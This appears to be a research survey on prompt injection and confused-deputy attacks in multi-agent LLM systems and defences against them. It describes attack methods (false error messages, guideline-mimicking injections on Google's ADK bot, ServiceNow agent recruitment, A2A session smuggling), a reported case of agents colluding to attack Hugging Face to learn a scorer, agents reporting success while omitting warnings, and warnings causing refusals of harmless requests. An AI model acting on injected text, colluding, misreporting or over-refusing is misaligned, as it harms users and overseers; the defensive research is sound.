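The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between the models is still useful. Failed attacks on GPT-4o usually failed because the model ignored the hostile text, while those on GPT-3.5 Turbo more often failed because the model made mistakes. When GPT-4o did follow the hostile instruction, it copied it more accurately and carried out the harmful tasks more reliably than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee and Tiwari concluded that a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

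Researchers also tried labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it, but the label shows only the most recent sender rather than the outsider who wrote the instruction.

### Hijacking a team with a false error message

The best independent evidence that a model's refusals don't protect a team of agents came four months before the study by Lupinacci and colleagues. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents. They disguised their hostile text as an error message to make it seem that a file could be viewed only by running it as a program.

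In the simplest case, a user asks the system to show what is in a file. An orchestrator sends the job to a file-reading agent, which returns the file's contents, including the false error message. The orchestrator treats the message as a real error report and instructs a third agent, which can run code, to run the file. Running the file opens a connection that gives the attacker control of the computer.

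Triedman and colleagues explain the weakness by distinguishing data from metadata. Data is the content that agents produce or retrieve, and metadata is the information they use to coordinate, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator has to respond to metadata, because a system that stopped at every error would be of little use. If text in a file can pass for an error message, whoever wrote the text can influence which agent acts next. In Hardy's terms, the file-reading agent is a confused deputy, and the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as output from a trusted agent.

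Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, all close to their default settings. In AutoGen, they tested three ways of choosing the next agent: the Magentic-One and Selector orchestrators, and a fixed rotation called Round Robin. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although the Gemini models did not work with Crew AI. They ran each combination of three error messages and two user requests ten times, for a total of 60 runs per pairing of model and orchestrator. They altered the code-running agent so that it recorded a successful attack and stopped instead of running the malicious program.

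The table gives success rates for an attack that began with a malicious web page. The page led the system to download a file and then run it. The last row shows how often the same systems ran malicious code when the user openly asked them to.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
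| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |
| Direct request, average of all systems | 0% | 6% | 37% | 41% |

Triedman and colleagues also tried three older templates for indirect injection, which succeeded in 0% or 1% of runs in the systems where they tested them. The models successfully read a harmless file or web page in 86% to 100% of runs, so in some set-ups the newer attack worked almost as reliably as the ordinary task it imitated.

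The paper's headline figure for the web attack is an average success rate of 45% to 64%, depending on the system. This seems to be an error. AutoGen's per-model results for this attack average 67% to 77%, but the paper lists those averages under a different attack that uses a local file. The two sets of averages were probably swapped. If so, the headline figure understates the web attack's success rate, but the conclusion is the same.

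Other versions of the attack succeeded less often. When one web page contained both the false error and the malicious program, the average success rate against AutoGen fell to about 20%. When a screenshot replaced the readable text, the rate was 27% to 36%. In Crew AI, an attack that made the agents collect a user's personal details and send them to the attacker worked in 3% to 65% of runs, depending on the models and on whether it began with a file or a web page.

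The claim that the attack works where agents resist injection fits the OpenAI models well but the Gemini models poorly. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when asked directly, yet the web attack succeeded against it in more than half of the runs in every system. The Gemini models never refused the direct request and often carried it out. In MetaGPT, asking directly worked in 50% of runs across the four models, slightly more often than the attack did.

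The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of having a team, because the direct requests, the older templates and the false error messages all went to the same teams of agents. It mostly compares wordings. A direct request states the harmful action openly, while the false error makes running the file look like a step in the user's own task. A single agent that could both read files and run code might also have been fooled, but no condition tested this. The large gap is therefore consistent with the controlled experiments, in which rewording alone made several models more compliant.

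The logs are better evidence that splitting the work among several agents matters. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognized the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code. It then reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the danger, and the orchestrator told it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a comment saying nobody should run it, and the code-executing agent ran it. Triedman and colleagues conclude that the root cause is not a lack of safety training in the individual agents.

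They give no rate for these incidents, which may be uncommon. But the incidents show how a warning can disappear in the same way as provenance. Each agent sees only what its colleagues pass on, and one agent's refusal doesn't restrict the others.

Lupinacci and colleagues varied the route by which a malicious command reached a model, which more directly tests whether models treat other agents differently from people. Triedman and colleagues always began with outside content and let each framework generate its own requests between agents. This more closely resembles an attack on a working system, but it does not show whether an agent would have obeyed a person who sent the same request.

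The studies also explain the problem differently. Lupinacci and colleagues suspect a gap in safety training, whereas Triedman and colleagues blame the lack of rules about which inputs a system should trust. If the second explanation is right, training a model to suspect other agents would solve only part of the problem, because a request to run the user's own file gives the model little reason for suspicion. Both studies support the claim that a model's refusals don't protect a team of agents, but Triedman's adds little support for the idea that models place special trust in other AI systems.

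The models in both studies are now old. More recently, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 attack routes against a system of six agents and found an injection success rate of 31.2% before adding any defences.

### A support ticket at ServiceNow

Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in commercial products. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets, and its AI agents are called Now Assist. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that these agents could recruit one another on an attacker's behalf (The Hacker News, November 2025).

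ServiceNow's default settings put agents that serve the same chat channel in one team and let them find each other. Costello set up two agents for an administrator. One categorized tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He also created a low-privilege user who could file tickets but couldn't read other people's. That user filed a ticket with an instruction in the description. When the administrator asked for help with the ticket, the first agent read the instruction and brought in the second. The agents then read a ticket that the user had no right to see and copied its contents into the user's own ticket.

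In other tests, Costello's instructions got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outsider. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during his tests but did not prevent the attack.

The access rules failed because the agents ran with the privileges of the person who started the conversation, an administrator. A check on the secret ticket would have correctly shown that an administrator may read it. To stop the attack, the check would have had to take into account who wrote the description in the first ticket, but by then the agents were acting in the administrator's name.

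ServiceNow told Costello that it intended the agents to behave this way, and it updated its documentation to make the behaviour clearer. AppOmni advises customers to require human approval for powerful tools and to put agents with different duties in separate teams. AppOmni describes only Costello's own tests and no attack on a customer. It sells a product that monitors Now Assist agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but it describes the steps in enough detail for others to check them.

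### A trusted bot at Google

The Google case involved automation on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. Google uses it to publish the Python version of its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents. Anyone can report a problem by opening an issue or propose a code change in a pull request. In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) described how an outsider could use one of the project's agents to start another. He works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems.

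Some of Google's agents read issues and pull requests from the public and posted comments on them. Others had more privileges and started only when a trusted person posted a specific command as a comment. The public-facing agents posted through an account called adk-bot. Google had set it up as an ordinary user account with collaborator status, so the system treated it as a trusted person. An outsider who persuaded a public-facing agent to post the command could therefore start a privileged agent.

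Lisichkin first tried this in a replica of the project. The agent ignored his instruction, apparently because its system prompt told it to follow the project's guidelines for contributors. He then rewrote the instruction to look like a step in those guidelines, and the agent posted the command. This gave him a way to obtain an access token. An attacker with that token could have edited other people's comments and approved proposed changes in a bot's name, creating a convincing but fake record of review. A human maintainer would still have had to accept the malicious code.

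Within days, Google added two new workflows, the scripts that start its agents automatically. They had the same flaw, with more serious consequences. A public issue could make one agent post the command that started a second agent, which wrote code fixes. Lisichkin showed that an attacker could then run any program on the second agent's machine and steal adk-bot's long-lived access token. The same machine held a Google API key and a Google Cloud credential.

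In this case, the first agent contributed authority but very little content. The second agent read the public issue itself, so the attacker's text reached it directly. The attacker needed the first agent only to get past a check on who had posted the command. The comment really did come from adk-bot, so the check worked as Google had designed it.

Google deleted the new workflows, along with another that analysed pull requests, in a patch dated 9 June 2026. It confirmed the fix to Lisichkin on 21 July. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) reported that the three files were still absent on 4 August. The flaw was in the project's automation, so installing the toolkit did not put it on users' machines.

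No one has confirmed any real harm. The demonstrations were Lisichkin's own, and The Hacker News found no sign of a real attack or a compromised release of the toolkit. It asked Google for evidence of exploitation and Pillar Security for details of the test environment, but neither had replied by publication. The stolen token's permissions are also unclear. Google judged the impact smaller than it first appeared because its staff review code internally before it enters the main codebase. However, Lisichkin gave Google a log of other people's attempts to inject instructions into the project's agents.

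Pillar Security calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. Costello's earlier tests used a commercial product, but he had set up the agents himself, whereas Google's agents were already working in a public project.

### When the colleague is the attacker

In the ServiceNow and Google cases, all the agents belonged to one organization and the attacker worked through them. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on what could happen when an agent belongs to the attacker. The report covers Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different organizations work together. Unit 42 calls the attack "agent session smuggling".

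The researchers built a financial assistant that could buy shares and a malicious research assistant that supplied market news. When a user asked for news, the financial assistant passed the question to the research assistant, which sent further messages in the same session before answering. In one demonstration, apparently harmless questions got the financial assistant to reveal its system instructions, its list of tools and its earlier conversation with the user. In another, hidden instructions got it to buy ten shares that the user had not ordered.

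The user would normally see only the final answer with the news. The financial assistant's log, however, contained the additional messages and showed that they came immediately from the research assistant. The financial assistant had this information and still followed the instructions. Better provenance records would not prevent this attack without limits on what a research assistant may ask for.

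Unit 42 found no flaw to fix in the A2A standard itself. It recommends that a person approve sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model cannot influence. Unit 42's demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but it gives no success rate and had not seen the attack elsewhere.

### An attack without an outsider

The real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was closer to collusion between agents than to the confused deputy. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, during a test of hacking skills in which OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, even though they recognized that attacking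 Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks. The plan came from the agents' own discussions, and no outside attacker injected instructions. Even a perfect record of where each request came from would have led back to other agents with the same aim.

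## What models are trained and told to do with other agents' messages

Once a hostile instruction can no longer be traced to the outsider who wrote it, the main safeguard left is the judgement of the model receiving it. Lupinacci and colleagues suspect that this judgement fails because developers designed their safety mechanisms for interactions between people and AI. That explanation is too broad, because OpenAI researchers have trained models since 2024 to resist instructions hidden in web pages as well as instructions from people. It is more plausible that training misses requests from other agents, because the ranking of sources in OpenAI's training papers doesn't include them.

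### Ranking the sources of instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that attacks such as prompt injection work because models often give text from strangers the same priority as text from the developer. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Their remedy was to train the model to prioritize system messages, then user messages, then its own earlier outputs, and finally tool outputs.

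Under this scheme, a model should still follow a low-ranking instruction that fits the higher-ranking ones, but ignore one that conflicts with them or is unrelated to them. For example, if the system message sets the model up to sell cars, the model should follow a user's request to answer in Spanish but ignore a request to act as a gardening assistant.

Wallace and colleagues built two kinds of training example. The first kind covered instructions the model should follow. They split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, put the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. The second kind covered instructions the model should ignore. They trained it to answer as if it had never seen those instructions, or to refuse if it could not usefully continue.

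The examples of indirect injection came from web browsing. One model planted instructions in search results and earned a reward whenever it confused another model, which then learned to give the answer it would have given without the planted text. For these examples, Wallace and colleagues assumed that every instruction in a web page or tool output was unwanted.

They applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules, improved by more than 30%, although the training had included no jailbreaks. The training also made the model sometimes ignore or refuse harmless requests.

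### Training against an attacker that adapts

OpenAI's main published successor to this work is a training dataset. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use an order of four roles: system, developer, user and tool. They also state the rule mathematically. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role, counting down from the system. Then

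$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model starts with every possible response and goes through the roles from the top. At each role, it keeps only the responses that also satisfy that role's instructions. If this would leave no response, it skips those instructions.

Each training task has a simple high-ranking instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program that checks whether the answer obeyed it. An attacking model without safety guardrails writes a lower-ranking message designed to make the answer fail the check. It can test and revise the message a limited number of times. The model in training gets a reward for passing the check. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, to discourage the model from refusing everything.

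Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way and raised its average score on 16 tests of robustness from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, its score rose from 44% to 100%. The gain on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, was much smaller, from 88% to 91%. The model's scores on science and mathematics questions stayed about the same, but people liked its answers somewhat less. On questions typical of ChatGPT, it beat OpenAI's older o1 model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

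Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models on tasks from the dataset, offering bounties for success and letting them refine each attack. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. When a monitor also checked each answer for violations, they succeeded in 7.1%. The researchers then trained an attacking model against a fixed copy of the trained model. The attacking model's success rate started low and rose as it learned, but it rose more slowly when the monitor was on.

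Other groups have extended the training. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) teaches models to reason, before they act, about which instruction has priority, but it covers only system and user messages. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), which examines failures in reasoning models, ranks system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool responses. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels and reports that no published training method had used more than three or four.

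*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) adds training cases in which two messages set different goals. Existing training sets lacked such cases and mostly covered conflicts over constraints on how to do a task. The supplier's brochure creates a conflict between goals, because deleting a file has nothing to do with the employee's question about delivery terms. The paper's tests cover conflicts in which system messages should take priority over user messages, system messages over tool messages, and user messages over tool messages.

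### How a peer request gains rank

In Wallace and colleagues' priority ranking, "model outputs" are the model's own earlier replies. Text from a different model gets the rank of whatever type of message the application puts it in, which can raise the priority of a hostile instruction.

In the office with two agents, the brochure reaches the calling agent as tool output, which has the lowest rank. If the agent acts on the hidden line, it writes a request, which ranks one level higher in its own conversation because it is model output. The application then delivers the request to the invoked agent as a user message, which ranks one level higher again, just below the system message. The supplier's line has risen two levels, although nobody decided to trust the supplier.

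*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) finds that Anthropic and Google rank message roles in a similar way to OpenAI, under slightly different names. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) compares four message formats from the three companies. The paper puts any task that an application presents as a user request at the user level and assigns model outputs no level of their own.

Training a model to respect ranks more strictly cannot correct a rank that the application assigned wrongly. It might even make the invoked agent more obedient, since only the developer's and provider's instructions outrank a request in a user message. Consistent with this, Syed and Yasaei found that most models follow a malicious instruction more often when it appears in a user message than when it appears in tool material. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* warns more generally that attackers can exploit a well-trained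 model through a poorly configured harness, the software that runs the model as an agent.

The hierarchy also has a limit unrelated to rank. It only settles conflicts between instructions, so training a model to follow it doesn't protect against a malicious peer request that no written instruction rules out. Suppose the invoked agent's system message tells it to manage the file server and leave the payroll folder alone. Under Guo and colleagues' formula, the agent should ignore a request to delete payroll files, because no response could satisfy both instructions. But it should carry out a request to delete an old agenda, because that request is compatible with the system message.

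The same training is more useful one step earlier, in the calling agent. That agent still has both the employee's question and the brochure in its context, where the brochure correctly has the lowest authority. If the calling agent ignores the hidden line, the invoked agent never receives the malicious request. Hierarchy training may therefore reduce this kind of privilege escalation without teaching any model to distrust other agents.

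A model may resist malicious requests from other agents even if its published training recipe contains no examples of messages from them. Wallace and colleagues improved resistance to jailbreaks without training on them, and Guo and colleagues saw gains on safety questions that their dataset did not contain. Resistance to malicious instructions from users and web pages may well carry over in part to those from agents. But the gains in *IH-Challenge* were uneven. The score for conflicts between system and user messages rose from 84% to 95%, while the score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. Training can improve resistance at one trust boundary (a point where text from a less trusted source reaches a more trusted component) without improving it at another, so the boundary between agents needs its own test.

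The published record supports some parts of the training-gap explanation better than others. Researchers have published the orders of priority, the test results and how they built the examples, and OpenAI has released the *IH-Challenge* data. The full training data of the models that Lupinacci and colleagues tested are mostly unpublished, and any of the models' developers may have trained on messages between agents without reporting it. It is reasonable to infer from the published recipes that safety training neglected the boundary between agents, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

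### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. It gives the highest authority to root rules that no message can override. Instructions from the system, the developer and the user follow in that order. Below them are guidelines, which a model may set aside when the context suggests it should. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority, so a model should ignore any instructions in them unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to them.

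Under these rules, another agent's request has a user's authority if it arrives as plain text in a user message, and no authority if the developer quotes it or returns it as tool output. The model has little way to check whether the application chose the right role. According to the *Model Spec*, a model used through OpenAI's API cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

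The provision for delegation lets developers give a calling agent limited authority. An office could quote the calling agent's requests and add a developer message that allows the invoked agent to carry out some of them, such as moving and renaming files, but not deletions. This would block the deletion ordered in the brochure, but also any deletion that an employee wanted.

The rule on tools also has an exception. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the October 2025 edition clarified that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, when doing so matches what the user intended and avoids unintended side effects. The exception is reasonable, since a coding agent has to be able to follow the set-up notes it reads in a project. But an invoked agent that starts in a fresh conversation knows the user's intentions only from the calling agent, so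 anyone who misleads the calling agent also controls what the invoked agent learns about those intentions.

Two principles that OpenAI added in September 2025 may be more useful here because they apply regardless of who sent the request. A model should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and it should prefer reversible actions to irreversible ones. An invoked agent that obeyed the brochure but followed the second principle might move the agenda to a holding folder instead of deleting it, so the office could recover the file.

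OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* again in August 2026. Its summary lists changes concerning teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, along with a few other small changes. It does not mention any change to the ranking of instructions.

OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the document a "north star" and present tests of how well models follow it. Although the written rules are good evidence of what OpenAI wants from its models, they are weak evidence of what the models do when another agent sends them a malicious command.

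### When the orchestrator stands in for the user

A rule that agents should never obey other agents would break most teams of agents. In the systems that Lupinacci and colleagues built, only the calling agent dealt with the user, and the other agents worked entirely from what it passed on. An agent in this position has no user whose wishes it could put ahead of the calling agent's.

Ordinary products often work the same way. A person asks an orchestrator for something, and the orchestrator divides the job among its subagents. Its messages then carry the person's authority, at least for that job. The orchestrator is in effect each subagent's user, so it is accurate for the developer to put its messages in the user role.

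Messages from subagents to the orchestrator are easier to handle. The orchestrator needs facts from these reports and seldom needs orders, so it loses little by treating them as information without authority. But this rule doesn't stop every attack. In the one that Triedman and colleagues designed, the file-reading agent reported a false error message, and the orchestrator decided on its own to run the file. An orchestrator that ignored every instruction in its subagents' reports could still make that mistake, because it would be acting on false information.

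When an orchestrator sends a request down the chain, it would be sensible to limit its authority to that of the person it is working for, and only for the task that person gave it. The invoked model cannot work out either limit from the request, since the calling agent wrote it and may be mistaken about both. Software outside the model can record the person and the task, but developers can only try to influence how the model reads the message.

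### Labels that show the source

One way to do this is to mark each piece of text with its source. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari added the sender's name to each message. This is easy to do because the application already knows which agent sent what, but the name doesn't show when text came from an outsider such as the supplier.

Models also have to use the label. Gong and colleagues found that describing a message as unverified had little effect on whether models accepted its factual claims. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, labels had a harmful influence, and hiding them worked better as a defence than showing them.

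A more ambitious kind of label states how much authority the text has. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* that a handful of fixed roles cannot represent all the sources an agent deals with, including other agents. In their method, the application surrounds each instruction with markers that contain a number, and a rule at the start of the input tells the model to follow the instruction with the lower number when two conflict. An office could use this to give peer requests their own level between users and tools.

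Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. The frontier models of early 2026 completed about 40% of them correctly, and none reached 50%. Accuracy fell as the number of levels grew. Changing the format of the labels but not their meaning lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%.

The scoring was strict, however. A model failed a task if it broke any instruction that should have taken priority, and each coding task had about six. A model that followed each one 86% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 40% of such tasks. An office with two agents and one peer request at a time would be much less demanding.

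The tests contained no attackers, because Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure only whether models could apply the ranking. A real attacker could try to write the markers into a brochure, so the application would have to remove or neutralize any that arrive in outside text. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the application assigns the numbers by source, so an outsider's order would still get the calling agent's number if that agent passed it on as its own.

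Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, use source information in a different way, which doesn't rely on the model to respect a label. Their system, AttnLocate, works in three steps:

1. When the model writes a tool call, AttnLocate collects the attention weights, which are numbers that govern how strongly the model draws on each part of its input.
2. A small neural network uses these weights to pick out the stretch of text that appears to have prompted the call.
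3. AttnLocate looks up who supplied that text, and flags the call as malicious if the supplier lacks the authority for it.

In tests on injected documents and malicious tool descriptions, AttnLocate caught 93.4% of unauthorized calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. These false alarms add up because agents make many calls. If the errors were independent, a job with ten legitimate calls would trigger at least one false alarm about half the time. AttnLocate also needs access to the model's internals. Companies that run their own models and providers of commercial models have this access, but the providers' customers generally do not.

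Gao and colleagues did not test requests between agents. If applied to the invoked agent, the method would probably trace the deletion only as far as the calling agent's request, as an ordinary label would. It might do better on the calling agent. In the systems that Lupinacci and colleagues built, agents contact one another through a tool, so sending a request is itself a tool call. The brochure is still in the calling agent's input when it makes that call, so AttnLocate could in principle identify the brochure as the text behind the request. This experiment seems promising because the method would act at the last point where anyone can still find the outsider's text.

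### Warnings and planted memories

Developers who cannot inspect or retrain a model can still change its system prompt. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of warning and two kinds of false memory as defences, and measured how much each reduced cooperation between agents. The study simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a manager called Atlas and an agent that operated a robot. Once the agents had begun a normal task, one of them received a malicious instruction to make the laboratory carry out a dangerous reaction. The attack succeeded if the instruction spread far enough for an agent to start that reaction.

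The defences worked as follows:

- A passive warning in the system prompt told every agent to watch for suspicious messages and not to depart from its usual rules.
- An active warning also told agents to alert their colleagues.
- A passive planted memory added an invented event to the start of each agent's history, in which the agent received a malicious request and refused it.
- An active planted memory showed the agent refusing and then warning the others.

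The invented events were unrelated to dangerous reactions. In one, Atlas asked for the laboratory's microscopes to be sent to an outside address.

To measure how often agents would still accept harmless requests, Peigné and colleagues took 30 agents from ordinary simulations and gave them six harmless but unusual requests. The table gives the share of simulations in which the attack failed and the share of harmless requests that agents accepted. The averages cover five OpenAI models from 2024.

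| Defence | Attack failed, average | Harmless requests accepted, average | Attack failed, GPT-4o (August 2024) | Harmless requests accepted, GPT-4o (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% | 100% | 26.1% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Passive memory | 83.3% | 87.5% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Active memory | 90.0% | 87.6% | 94.4% | 92.2% |

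The warnings cut the average attack success rate from about 23% to 12 or 13%, but they could also make a model much less useful. With the active warning, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o stopped every attack but refused five out of six harmless requests. A developer who measured only security would have missed those refusals and considered the result excellent.

The active memory gave about the same protection as the warnings, with no visible loss of cooperation. It stopped slightly more attacks, but the difference is too small to mean much because each model went through only 36 simulations per defence. The difference in cooperation is far larger and much less likely to be due to chance. Perhaps an example helps a model recognise malicious requests, while a general warning only makes it less likely to cooperate with anything unusual.

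No defence worked for every model. The passive memory did not help GPT-4o-mini, which failed in half of the simulations with or without it. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse with warnings than without them. The attack on it failed in 66.7% of simulations with the active warning, compared with 86.1% with no defence.

Cooperation was measured with unusual requests, which a suspicious agent is most likely to refuse, so it may drop less on everyday work than it did in these tests. Peigné and colleagues also point out that accepting requests is only one part of working together.

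More recent experiments by Liu and colleagues also suggest that a sentence in the system prompt can have a large effect. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek complied with far fewer reworded harmful requests when instructed to evaluate each task independently than when given a claim of approval or a neutral prompt.

Reminders also seem to help less as models improve. Guo and colleagues tested added safeguards, such as stating the order of priority in the system prompt or repeating the high-ranking instruction after the low-ranking one. Most of these, including the repeated instruction, made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust. After hierarchy training, further gains were small and came with a larger loss of ability, and some safeguards made the model less robust.

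Peigné and colleagues used 12 fixed attack prompts and acknowledge that testing only simple attacks and defences is a major limitation. Their attackers did not know about the defences and could not adjust to them, though there is some reason to expect that adjusting would work. The request for the microscopes opens with "URGENT", and so do two of the hostile messages that the paper reproduces. An agent may have learned from its false memory to distrust alarming messages, in which case an attacker could write a calm one. Liu and colleagues found that harmful requests reworded as routine work got past several models more often than openly harmful ones did.

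The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body, acknowledges that defenses against prompt injection and memory poisoning are unfinished. Warnings and planted memories are hard to use against malicious peer requests because they make an agent suspicious of what looks strange. It may then refuse an employee's odd but legitimate request, while the brochure request to remove an old agenda looks like routine housekeeping.

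## Checking authority outside the model

A short program between the invoked agent and its terminal can check whether anyone entitled to order a deletion has ordered this one. If nobody has, it can refuse to run the command, even if a hostile request looks normal and the agent has accepted it. The program doesn't take documents such as brochures as input, so text in them can't change its decision. It does need reliable information about who requested what, and someone has to specify what each person and each task is allowed to do.

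### Permissions that travel with the task

In the office with two agents, the employee's question about delivery terms would go through such a check as follows:

1. The employee signs in and asks the question. The application creates a permission record that names the employee and lists what this task may do, which is to search and read the supplier folder.
2. The calling agent reads the brochure and, misled by the hidden line, asks the invoked agent to remove the meeting agenda.
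3. The application delivers the request with the permission record attached. Neither agent can edit the record, because the application keeps it apart from the text that the models read and write.
4. The invoked agent accepts the request and writes a tool call to delete the file.
5. Before the call reaches the terminal, a program compares it with the record. The record doesn't include deletion, so the program refuses the call.

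The attack has fooled both models, and the agenda is still there.

The rule behind the last step is simple. Let $G_0$ be the set of actions that the user's task permits, and let $G_i$ be what remains after the $i$-th handoff between agents. An agent may pass on fewer permissions than it received but never more, so

$$G_0 \supseteq G_1 \supseteq \dots \supseteq G_n.$$

The program runs an action $a$ only when $a \in G_n \cap T$, where $T$ is the set of actions that the invoked agent's own account can perform. Most systems check only whether $a$ is in $T$. Tymshare's operating system had the same flaw, because it checked only the compiler's permissions.

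*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies this rule to agents. A trusted component turns the user's authorization into a root grant, which specifies the task's purpose, the data and operations involved, where the data may go and how far agents may delegate. Each delegation can narrow the grant but not widen it. The design also addresses cancelled tasks, since an agent could otherwise keep using an access token that still works after the user cancels. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues for the same narrowing and for finer permissions, such as read-only access to particular rows of a database.

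The tool can check a requester's authority only if the record of who made the request reaches it. *EAIR* (2026), which examines teams of agents in companies, treats passing on the requester's identity and checking it inside the tool as separate layers. The tool refuses a request if no trusted requester accompanies the handoff, or if the specialist agent names a different requester from the one the system passed on. A company that installs only the tool check would therefore block every delegated request, including legitimate ones. Overnight jobs that no particular person started would need an identity of their own.

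A permission record also helps when nobody is attacking. *MasDrift* (2026) points out that delegation can pass on a goal without the limits the user set. If the employee asks an agent to tidy the folder but leave the agendas alone, the calling agent might pass on only the request to tidy. A record that excludes the agendas would preserve that limit even if the agent omitted it.

The check can fail if the record gives the agents all of the employee's rights rather than only those the task needs. If the employee may delete agendas, the deletion prompted by the brochure then passes. Similarly, the agents at ServiceNow acted with an administrator's full privileges. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes unscoped delegation, which hands over authority that an agent can reuse for any task, from scoped delegation, which limits it by resource, operation, time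 and purpose. It uses "authority drift" for cases where the permission at the tool has become broader, or harder to trace, than the one the user originally granted.

Permissions are easy to scope for a question about delivery terms, which needs only read access, but much harder to scope for a request to tidy a folder. A person could approve a list of permissions for each such task, though this would take time. A model could instead derive the list from the employee's words before any agent reads outside text, which would at least keep the brochure from influencing it. The list would still have to be broad enough to allow useful work without including permissions an attacker could misuse.

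### A pipeline with a compromised reviewer

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what an outside check adds once a model's judgement has failed. Their pipeline had four parts:

- The Supervisor, which was ordinary code, passed each task along in a fixed order.
- The Researcher gathered information.
- The Validator reviewed the task and approved or rejected it.
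- The Executor carried out approved actions on a sandboxed database of 1,000 email headers from the Enron collection.

The Researcher and the Validator ran on the same Gemma 4 model. Safin and colleagues wrote 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran each three times per condition.

The Executor acted only if it had a valid signed token and a policy oracle permitted the action. The token tied an approval to a single task and worked only once. The oracle was a program that checked the action against a written policy, regardless of the approval.

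In the memory poisoning attack, a compromised routine took the Validator's place and forged its approvals. In the agent hijacking attack, the Researcher retrieved a document falsely claiming that someone had already approved the task. The Validator then read the Researcher's summary without being told where the claim came from.

A test that records only the final action cannot distinguish a reviewer that resisted an attack from one that failed while a later check saved the system. Safin and colleagues therefore measured a Judgment Bypass Rate,

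$$\mathrm{JBR} = \frac{N_b}{N_a},$$

where $N_a$ is the number of unsafe tasks that came with an attack and $N_b$ is the number of those in which the attack bypassed the Validator's genuine review. They compared it with the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out.

| Attack | Authorization check | Judgment Bypass Rate | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
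| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Agent hijacking, with Observer | On | 4.2% | 0% | 7.4% |

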